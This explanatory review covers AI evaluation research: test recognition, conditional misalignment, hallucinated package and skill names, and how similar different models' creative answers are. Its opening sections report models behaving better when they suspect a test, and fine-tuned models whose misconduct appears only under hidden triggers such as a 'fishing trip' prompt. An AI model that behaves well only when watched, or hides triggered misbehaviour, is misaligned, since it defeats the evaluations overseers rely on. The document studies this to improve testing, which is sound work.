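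Researchers can check whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by asking it to tell test transcripts from real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses both methods. It also explains that recognition may be unavoidable, because many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A well-informed model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

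In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues searched the reasoning of several models and found suspicion most often in the Claude 4.5 family. In one environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion in 96% of the transcripts they searched and misbehaved in 89% of runs. In another, about leaking information, it voiced suspicion in 81% of transcripts and never misbehaved in 1,448 runs. The two environments differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of suspicion on misbehaviour. The full data did not settle what that effect is either.

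Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are more informative. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises two from 2025, one by OpenAI and Apollo Research and one by Anthropic. In both, suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its misconduct, so at least some of those models' good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that they were being tested.

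### Good behaviour that depends on the context

A model can also pass a test without recognising that it is being tested, if nothing in the test triggers the bad behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced such models deliberately. They started from emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, may also start giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Developers can apparently cure this by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training on them afterwards.

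In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They asked the model eight standard questions, 100 times each, and found no misaligned answers. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of answers were misaligned.

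The table shows results for models trained on insecure code. In the first three rows, the altered prompts included a request to format the answer as a Python string. In the last row, they presented the question as teaching material, because the training examples contained requests for insecure code for legitimate purposes such as teaching.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training data |
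|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | near 0% | 7.1% |

Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of prompt in the teaching experiment, so the altered prompts alone did not cause the behaviour. The results also varied between models. GPT-4o, trained on the same data as GPT-4.1 in the last row, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers to the teaching prompts.

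The rule of three bounds a model's rate of misconduct only on prompts like those tested, and more runs don't remove that limit. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800, the upper bound is about 0.4% for similar questions. The poisoned-recipe model stayed within that bound on the standard questions, but its rate on the fishing-trip prompt was about 20 times the bound. Likewise, zero violations in thousands of insider-trading runs put no bound on how often the same model would commit violations in a different job.

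Dubiński and colleagues knew which contexts to try because they had chosen the training data. Outsiders would find the triggers hard to guess. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, always preceded by the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, the trained models almost never gave Hitler as their name, but some did when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Because the experiments used small-scale fine-tuning, they show that a model can pass tests and still misbehave in other contexts, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

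## Invented software names that recur across runs and across models

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When language models write code, they sometimes name packages that don't exist. This behaviour is easy to score because researchers can look up each name in the registry and check whether different runs or models give the same one. Repeated names are a security risk because someone could publish harmful software under a name that models keep recommending.

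In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models produce 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and half were tasks that a model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code or the original task would need. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were names missing from the package registries. The average was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models.

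### Ten runs of the same prompt

To measure persistence, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the original names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none. Since 58% came back more than once, about 3% must have come back exactly once and 15% between two and nine times.

Such a split means that some names are much more persistent than others. If every name had an even chance of recurring in each run, only about one in a thousand would appear in all ten runs, and about one in a thousand in none. An average recurrence rate of around 50% would therefore describe very few of the names. Ten runs are too few to measure any single name's rate precisely.

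Temperature may explain part of the split. In their main test, Spracklen and colleagues generated code at temperature 0.7 but asked about packages at 0.01, where a model nearly always gives its top answer. If they kept these settings for the repeats, names that came from asking about the original task would almost always recur, while names that depended on newly written code could disappear when the code changed.

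Convergence across models was much weaker. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one model, even though the 16 models included several from the same families. Rarity explains part of this. The 205,474 distinct names appeared 440,445 times in total, or about twice each on average, and a name that appears only once can't come from two models. More runs would produce some of these names in other models, but they would also produce new names.

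### The same prompts on newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Each model was given 39,969 prompts once, which produced 199,840 answers in total, with five missing. Because each prompt was run only once per model, the data can be used to measure convergence across models but not persistence across runs. The figures below come from the November 2026 version, which corrects earlier versions.

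| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per mention and the lowest per answer. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and those answers contain no package names to count. All five rates per mention lie between 3.59%, the best result of 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo), and 5.2%, the average for that year's commercial models.

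### Measuring overlap with Jaccard similarity

Churilov compares two models' invented names using Jaccard similarity, the number of names in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of names two models share divided by the number of distinct names they invent between them. If one model invents four names and another invents six, with two in common, there are eight distinct names and J is 2/8 = 0.25. J is 0 when the models share no names and 1 when their sets of names are identical. The mean J across the ten pairs of models was 0.219. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest J, 0.342, with 344 shared names out of 1,005 distinct names.

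These values can make the overlap look smaller than it is, because J divides the number of shared names by the number of distinct names from both models combined. If the two sets are equal in size, the share of each set that also appears in the other is 2J/(1 + J). A J of 0.219 then means that the models share about 36% of their names, and a J of 0.342 means they share about 51%.

Random variation between runs also keeps J well below 1. Suppose a model invents a particular name in half of its runs. Two runs will both contain the name a quarter of the time, and at least one will contain it three quarters of the time. If this were true of every name the model invented, the Jaccard similarity between two of its own runs would be 1/3. In general, if a share q of the names from one run recur in the next, J = q/(2 − q).

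In the repetition data from Spracklen and colleagues, q is between 0.46 and 0.57, so two runs of the same model would match at roughly 0.30 to 0.40. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini match each other about that closely. The comparison is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues tested different models and a name can also recur under another prompt. Running all the prompts a second time on the 2026 models would show how closely each model's two runs match.

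Sharing a developer did not make two models' invented names more alike here. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similarity of 0.176, close to the lowest value for any pair (0.173).

### Names that all five models invented

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Churilov suggests two explanations. The models may have learned the same wrong names from shared training data, such as tutorials that call a package by an informal name. Or they may extend the same familiar naming patterns to packages that don't exist. Churilov cannot tell these apart without experiments that control what a model is trained on.

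The prompt could also cause the models to agree on a name. All five received the same task, and its wording can suggest a name, particularly when another model wrote the task from a package description. One check would be to describe each task in several ways and see whether the models still produce the same name.

Of the 104 common names, 54 differ from a registered package's name by a single character. This suggests that the models often make the same mistake in a real name. But PyPI and npm together list about five million names, so some near matches will be coincidences.

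### How stricter checks reduced the common set

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 common names. They compared the models' names with package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages, and treated the names used to load packages in code as package names. In Python, the two can differ. For example, a programmer installs the image package Pillow but loads it as PIL, so PIL in a model's code is not a mistake.

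For the November version, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all the checks agreed. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer. 25 of the names were registered after the models gave them, and these still count as invented.

The reported count of 127 was wrong even by the old method, which gives 139 on the stored data. Of those 139, 26 were correct names for loading a package, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error and three could not be settled, which leaves 104. The same checks lowered each model's measured rate of invention by about a fifth.

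Scoring errors of this kind distort convergence more than they distort rates. Every competent model will write the correct loading name, so counting it as an invention creates false agreement. Such names made up 2% of all Python candidates in the earlier data, but 21% of the Python names common to all five models.

The rates in other studies also depend heavily on what counts as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that excluding the names in Python's standard library, which comes with the language, lowered the average rate of invented Python package names across eight models from 32.3% to 24.7%.

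Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found a similar problem in Rust, a language whose packages are called crates and contain smaller units called modules. Nearly half of the invented crate names were real modules that the models had treated as crates. The overlap between models, measured by average Jaccard similarity, was about 0.44 for these names and about 0.16 for all other invented names.

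Some of the Rust names may be extraction errors rather than inventions. Five of the ten most frequent consist of the letter t followed by a real Rust type, apparently because the extraction program misread a tab character. Such an error would affect every model's output and could be mistaken for agreement between models.

### Repeated names for agent skills

AI agents can also invent the names of skills, which are small bundles of written instructions that teach an agent a task and that users download from registries. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, used 15,000 prompts to ask for skill recommendations in 12 configurations, four with models used directly and eight with models inside agent programs. Depending on the configuration, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names were invented.

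Yuan and colleagues compare these rates with the 5.2% and 21.7% for packages, but the package rates include every mention of a name, while these include each distinct name only once. If a model recommends one real skill 99 times and one invented skill once, its rate is 1% by the first method and 50% by the second.

To measure persistence, Yuan and colleagues ran 500 prompts ten times each in seven configurations. For each prompt and configuration, they counted how many of the ten runs produced the most frequent invented name, which they call the dominant name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced its dominant name in an average of 7.8 runs out of ten, and in all ten runs in 53% of cases. The open-weight models produced theirs in only 1.5 to 2.0 runs on average.

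Choosing the most frequent name after seeing the results biases these counts upward. Suppose a model picks at random from five equally likely invented names in each run. Over ten runs, a name chosen in advance will appear twice on average, while the most frequent name will appear about 3.8 times. Spracklen and colleagues avoided this bias by fixing the name before the repeats. Yuan and colleagues could avoid it with their existing data by choosing the dominant name from the first five runs and counting it in the last five.

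The bias is probably small for Claude Sonnet 4.6, since a name that appears in nearly every run would be the most frequent one in almost any sample. It matters more for the open-weight models. A dominant name must appear at least once to be chosen, so the lowest possible count is 1, and their counts of 1.5 to 2.0 are weak evidence of any persistence. Missing answers may also have kept these counts low, since the four open-weight agents recommended nothing for 69% to 82% of prompts in the main survey.

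The average of 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also depend on a small number of prompts. In this experiment, 50 names made up 96% of its invented recommendations. Unless many prompts led to the same names, only a few dozen of the 500 prompts can have contributed much to the average.

Across the seven configurations, 219 dominant names came from at least two models. Most of the models had finished training before the skills standard appeared in December 2025, so they are unlikely to have learned these names from skill registries. Naming habits carried over from other software are a more plausible source, and 15% of the distinct invented names exactly match a real package on PyPI or npm.

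The prompts also made similar answers more likely. Many described a real skill and asked for its name, and the prompts for recommendations required words joined by hyphens. Two models that shorten the same description into a few hyphenated words will sometimes produce the same name. Most configurations also allowed web search, so the models may have found the same pages.

### Counting names and counting events

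Yuan and colleagues report 5,669 distinct invented names, of which 5,259 (92.8%) each came from only one configuration and 410 (7.2%) came from two or more. The shared names account for a larger proportion of "hallucination events", at 15.3%.

Yuan and colleagues interpret the higher share of events as a sign that models recommend the shared names more often. But the total of 6,212 events is consistent with counting each name once per configuration, however often that configuration repeated it. The 5,259 unshared names would then account for 5,259 events, and the 410 shared names for the other 953, or about 2.3 each. This method counts every shared name at least twice. Even if each came from exactly two configurations, shared names would make up 820 of 6,079 events, or 13.5%, so most of the rise from 7.2% of names to 15.3% of events would come from the counting method.

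Two other features of the data make the 92.8% figure uncertain. The 12 configurations contain only nine models, because GPT-5.4-mini appears in three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two, so some names shared between configurations may come from a single model. The counts of invented names per configuration also add up to 18,338. If these counts covered the same 5,669 names, the average name would have come from more than three configurations, and 92.8% of the names could not be unique to one. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

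Churilov's data give stronger evidence that shared names are also frequent, because they include every mention. The 104 names common to all five models are 4.6% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Some increase is again unavoidable, because a name produced by all five models has at least five mentions. If each common name had exactly five, they would account for 12% of all mentions. They average 26 mentions, compared with fewer than two for the other names.

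The share of distinct names measures how varied the models' inventions are, while the share of mentions measures how often a user would see a name that other models also invent. Names common to all the models can make up a large share of mentions even when most distinct names come from only one model.

### Agreement between models as a filter

If most invented names come from one model and real names come from many, agreement between models can help separate real names from invented ones. Suppose two models independently give the correct name 60% of the time and otherwise pick at random from the same 20 wrong names. They will agree on the correct name in 36% of cases and on a wrong one in 0.8%, so about 98% of their agreements will be correct. If both models instead give the same wrong name whenever they are wrong, they will agree on it in 16% of cases, and about 69% of their agreements will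 be correct.

Yuan and colleagues tested a filter that accepts a skill name only if more than one model gives it. Requiring two models removed 92.8% of the invented names but kept only 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three removed over 98% of the invented names and kept 21.9% of the real ones. If there were 1,000 real and 1,000 invented names, the two-model rule would accept 448 real and 72 invented ones, so 86% of the accepted names would be real.

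Academic references are also more likely to be real when models or runs agree on them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had ten models produce 69,557 citations, of which 58% matched a real publication. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. When one model gave the same citation in at least two of its three runs of a prompt, the work was real 88.9% of the time. The two rules set different thresholds, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much more reliable agreement between models is than repetition within one.

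*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) points out that choosing a model's most common answer across repeated runs fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's invented skill names would pass such a test. The paper proposes combining models with different training data and methods, on the hypothesis that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

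Different models can make the same errors, as they also do on test questions. The 104 invented names that all five models in Churilov's study produced would pass even a unanimous vote of those models, and exactly four of the five produced another 128. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) warns that relying on consensus may amplify shared biases. Checking names against a package registry avoids this problem for unregistered names, but a registered package isn't necessarily safe.

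The evidence is less clear on whether the models in a vote should come from different developers. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as a backup when the smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept producing suspect package names. The backup also failed in 71 of 85 cases (84%), and Raj and Sahu recommend pairing models from different families. But they did not test such a pair on these prompts, which may have been difficult for any model. The low overlap between the names invented by the two Claude models in Churilov's study suggests that models from the same developer do not always invent the same names.

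## Open-ended writing: how alike different models' answers are

Two models can invent the same package name, but they will almost never write the same paragraph, so researchers need a measure of similarity to compare longer answers. They also need to know how similar two answers to the same request would be anyway. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 70 models and concluded that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give strikingly similar answers. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Allen School, University of Washington, 2026). Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) reanalysed part of the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and argued that the published evidence does not establish the effect.

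Jiang and colleagues took their requests from real conversations with GPT-4 models. They used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 that allow many good answers, and chose 100 of these for the main experiment, including "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Name one meaning of life". Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. Top-p sampling excluded the least likely tokens, which together make up about a tenth of the probability at each step, so the answers could vary slightly less than they would with temperature 1 alone.

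### Measuring similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and most have no meaning a person could name. The invented example below uses four numbers with obvious meanings.

| Answer | Time | Water | Cloth | Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
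| Time is a weaver | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| More oxygen would feed fires | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, a and b, and ignores their lengths:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

For the river and the weaver, the top of the fraction is 4 × 4 = 16. Each list has a length of √(16 + 9) = 5, so the cosine is 16/25 = 0.64. The two ideas are different, but their cosine is above 0 because both are about time. The river and the oxygen answer have nothing in common, so their cosine is 0. Two lists that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1.

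Jiang and colleagues embedded the answers with an OpenAI model and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of answers to the same request. For a typical model, the average among its own 50 answers was above 0.8 on 70% of the requests. This share was lower for small models, at 20% for Qwen2-0.5B compared with 92% for Qwen-Max, a much larger model from the same developer.

The table shows average similarities for four models. The values on the diagonal compare a model's answers with its other answers.

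| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Each model's answers are more similar to one another than to any other model's answers, but the gap is sometimes small. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different developers, have a similarity score of 0.81.

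Jiang and colleagues also measured how much different models' answers overlap. For each request, they pooled 1,250 answers, 50 from each of 25 models, then took the 50 most similar answers and counted the models that had written them. If each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. The average count was about 8.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this count also needs an upper reference point. If the model made no difference to the answer, the 50 would in effect be a random draw from the pool. Each model would have about a 12.5% chance of being missing from the draw, so the draw would contain about 22 models (25 × 0.875). The observed 8 is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Neither extreme is a proper null, though, because 25 truly varied writers answering the same request would also produce some similar answers, and nobody has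 measured what count they would give.

### How similar different ideas look

To judge whether a cosine of 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison and found a median cosine of about 0.11, with only one pair in 2,000 above 0.8. But this is a very weak baseline. A blurb for an invented religion and an essay on oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, so two answers that stick to the same request will be more alike than that, whoever writes them.

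Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter null from pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models, shared by the original team. They identified different ideas in two ways. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 100 answers per request and labelled each answer with one core idea. For 50 requests, a program grouped the answers by their embeddings, and pairs from different groups counted as different ideas. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second.

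| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas according to Claude's labels | 20% |
| Same request, different groups of embeddings | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs, from *Artificial Hivemind* | 61.2% |

The original pairs therefore pass the threshold 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. (The 61.2% comes from answers generated with min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety. The share under the usual settings was at least as high.)

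An excess of that size still implies considerable repetition. If 20% of different-idea pairs pass the 0.8 threshold, as in Claude's labels, and every same-idea pair does, then about 52% of the original pairs must express the same idea for 61.2% to pass. With the 32% figure in place of 20%, the share is about 43%. Both shares are minimums, because some same-idea pairs also fall below 0.8, and both are rough, because they apply rates from one set of answers to another.

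The similarity of 0.75 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far above the looser null of 0.11 but only slightly above the stricter null of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of that similarity could come from both models answering the same request in a similar format.

A single similarity threshold for all requests is hard to justify. In the analysis by groups of embeddings, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one request to 0.90 for another, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 requests. When a request specifies most of the content, the embeddings have little room to differ. Cosine similarity was also only modestly useful for telling whether two answers shared an idea. A randomly chosen same-idea pair had a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen different-idea pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

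The stricter null can understate convergence. All the answers came from language models, so any style that models share when writing about a topic also raises the similarity between answers with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign of a general house style, since answers to different requests were about equally similar within one model (0.111) and between models (0.109). But that comparison would not detect a shared style that appears only within a topic.

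### Metaphors for time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as reporting that answers from 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver". The evidence was a two-dimensional map of the answers' embeddings, in which each answer is a point. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions can make separate groups overlap. On the 43 models' answers, such a map captures only about 18% of the variation.

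The number of clusters found in the full embeddings depends heavily on how finely a method divides the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for metaphors on 12 topics, 50 times each. Their main analysis found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic, depending on the method. For the original answers about time, one method found 42 clusters and another found 4, while coarser settings produced 2. These counts are therefore weak evidence for either side.

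Labels based on the text are easier to interpret. The researchers labelled 15 answers by hand as examples, and Claude Fable 5 labelled the rest, recording everything that each answer compared time to. A second reader, also a language model, labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels, and agreed on whether a river was present in at least 98 of the 100 in each set.

| Time compared to | 43 original models, 2,150 answers | 15 newer models, 750 answers |
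|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

An answer with several metaphors counts in more than one row, so the newer models' column adds up to more than 100%. Among the newer models, 132 of the 750 answers offered a list of options, and nearly all the rarer metaphors came from these lists. Only five of the 15 models wrote such lists.

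Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of metaphors, which summarises this distribution, is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, the measure of uncertainty used above for moral choices. It equals 2 when answers are split equally between two metaphors. It was 1.86 for the single-metaphor answers and 6.23 when the menus were included.

The weaver cluster was therefore a mistake, but correcting it makes the answers look more uniform. If 85.1% of committed answers use a river, two chosen at random will both use one 72% of the time. In the original data, where 92.0% of single-metaphor answers used a river, both would use one 85% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this concentration and dispute only how it was described.

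In their October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues describe two visually prominent regions on the flat map, a weaker claim than the one quoted above. They also caution that answers to different requests are not a matched baseline.

Answers about time are unusually alike. For each of the 12 topics, Claude Fable 5 sorted two samples of 100 answers from the newer models by main idea. The table shows the share of answers with the most common idea alongside the average cosine similarity between all 750 answers, calculated from the published diversity scores.

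| Topic | Most common idea | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 72% | 0.72 |
| Time | 68% | 0.70 |
| The Internet | 63% | 0.72 |
| Travel | 42% | 0.65 |
| Ambition | 30% | 0.69 |
| Hope | 24% | 0.68 |
| Nature | 23% | 0.60 |

Answers about time and ambition have almost the same average cosine similarity, but the most common idea about time is more than twice as common as the most common idea about ambition. The cosines alone would suggest that models are equally repetitive on both topics. The labels are also imperfect, since a reader who treated streams and rivers as separate ideas would find more variety. Even so, the labels are closer to what people usually mean when they say models have the same ideas.

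Newer models do not seem to give more varied answers. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805 across the 12 topics, in line with the original finding that it typically exceeds 0.8.

### Rewording the request

Any ideas that models share might persist when a request is reworded, or might depend on its exact words. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and 42 models answered every version 20 times. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase.

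Jiang and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that answers stay fairly consistent under rewording. A fall of 0.04 is slight when measured from zero, but separate ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and the fall covers about a third to two fifths of the distance down to that level. A real change in ideas is therefore still possible, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different requests.

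Schaeffer and colleagues tested five larger changes to the metaphor request. One added only the word "creative". Others asked the model to avoid clichés, to draw on an unexpected field, or to work out what most models would write and do something else. The most effective change told the model it was a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery". These are query variations, not paraphrases, because each asks for something the original did not.

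All five wordings made the pooled answers more varied. With the poet instruction, the answers' average cosine similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.56, although they were also about a quarter shorter. Most of the added variety was among answers from the same model. The average positions of the 15 models hardly moved apart, and four of the five wordings brought them slightly closer together by the same cosine-based measure. However, two other measures, of how many directions the differences take, rose a little.

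It is less clear that the models produced more ideas. The most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but chance could easily explain that change. The share of answers that fitted no recognised idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. An idea had to appear in at least ten of 100 answers to count, so these answers could contain many new but rare ideas, or they could just be hard to label.

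These results bear on a disagreement about how to make models' answers less alike. *Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one and so allows a higher temperature. Most of the similarity remained, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods, especially since an earlier reanalysis had found no evidence that min-p increases variety. *Artificial Hivemind* also did not test any change to training. The objection is sound, but the prompts that Schaeffer and colleagues offer as a counterexample have not clearly produced more ideas either.

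### Rankings of originality

Rewording can also change which model looks most original. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet, a task that psychologists use to study human imagination. Three other language models judged whether each of ten features, such as movement and reproduction, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. A creature that rolls scores a point for movement, but one with six legs does not, because it still walks. The judges agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.91).

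Each model's score is its average over six versions of the task. Scores ranged from 3.3 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.6 for Ministral 3 14B, a small open-weight model. To test the effect of wording, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote five rewordings of the prompt and collected ten descriptions per model for each one. The median rank correlation between two wordings was 0.75. They had decided in advance to call a ranking stable if the correlation was at least 0.9, but only 2 of 30 comparisons reached that level. A model's score typically differed by 1.21 points between wordings, more than a third of the gap between the best and worst models. They advise against comparing scores or rankings from different wordings.

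Some of this instability is probably due to chance. Under the basic prompt, one model's scores for different descriptions had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. With ten descriptions per wording, the average scores of two samples from the same wording would typically differ by about half a point. By the reliability formula for repeated ratings, the rankings from two such samples would correlate at roughly 0.8. The 0.9 standard was therefore hard to reach even if wording had no effect. Repeating one wording would have shown how much of the shortfall was due to wording rather than chance.

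Asking directly for originality had a far larger effect. When the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, every model scored at least 8.7. GPT-6 Luna rose from 2.2 under the basic prompt to 8.8. A model that gives a conventional answer to a plain request may therefore still be able to give an original one.

### The missing comparison with people

The labels show that models concentrate on a few ideas for some requests, but not whether they do so more than people. The worry in *Artificial Hivemind* that models will narrow human creativity depends on that comparison. "Time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to Heraclitus. Neither study measured how often people choose a river. If 90% of people also did, the models would be reproducing ordinary human taste, whereas if 30% did, the models would be much narrower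 than the people they learned from.

A baseline of human answers has become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they did not use them as a baseline. Future studies will need some way to verify who wrote each answer.

*AlienBench* includes 100 people, recruited online and told not to use AI. Under the basic prompt they averaged 1.9 points, while the models' averages ranged from 2.2 to 6.9. But any feature that a description leaves out scores zero, which favours long descriptions, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen note that paid participants have reason to write quickly. The score also measures how far a creature departs from Earth animals, not how much it resembles other people's creatures, so a group could score highly even if everyone described the same floating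 jellyfish. People and models are easier to compare when each answer is a single word, because two answers either match exactly or don't, and researchers can compare them with norms for what people say.

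## One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared what models choose when almost any answer would do. Of the 96 prompts, 95 have the form "Name a tree" and one is "Pick a word". Every prompt ends with "Reply with one word only." The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The October version covers 105 models, each asked every prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1.

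A program reduces each reply to a single lowercase word, so "A common color is blue." counts as "blue". It merges plurals with singulars, then counts exact matches.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the pooled answers from all models. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. "Pick a word" allows any English word, but 372 of the 816 usable answers (46%) were "serendipity", followed by "apple" with 44, "ephemeral" with 30, "hello" with 25 and "lantern" with 24. The 816 answers included 122 distinct words.

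### Measuring how unusual an answer is

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which is higher the less often other models give that answer:

surprisal = −log₂((count + 1) / (N + V))

Here, count is how often the other models gave the answer, N is the total number of answers they gave to that prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers from all models. The formula leaves out the model's own answers so that a model that repeats an odd word eight times doesn't make that word look common. Without the added 1, a word that no other model gave would have a probability of 0 and an infinite surprisal.

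Of the 816 answers to "Pick a word", 372 were "serendipity". Suppose one model answered "serendipity" seven times and once gave a word that no other model gave. The other models then gave 808 answers, 365 of which were "serendipity".

- "Serendipity" scores −log₂(366 / (808 + 122)) = 1.35 bits.
- The unique word scores −log₂(1 / (808 + 122)) = 9.86 bits.

The model's average on this prompt is 2.41 bits, so one rare answer in eight adds more than a bit to its score. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. The table shows six examples.

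| Model | Score in bits | Answers other than the modal one | Answers no other model gave | Distinct answers in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 32% | 5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2.78 | 56% | 4% | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.51 | 56% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 43% | 0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 0% | 1.2 |

Phi-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the two extremes, 4.3 bits apart. This means that Phi-4's answers are typically about 20 times less likely among the other models than Claude Opus 4.5's. Phi-4 is an outlier, though, since the next model scores 3.68 and the median is 1.51.

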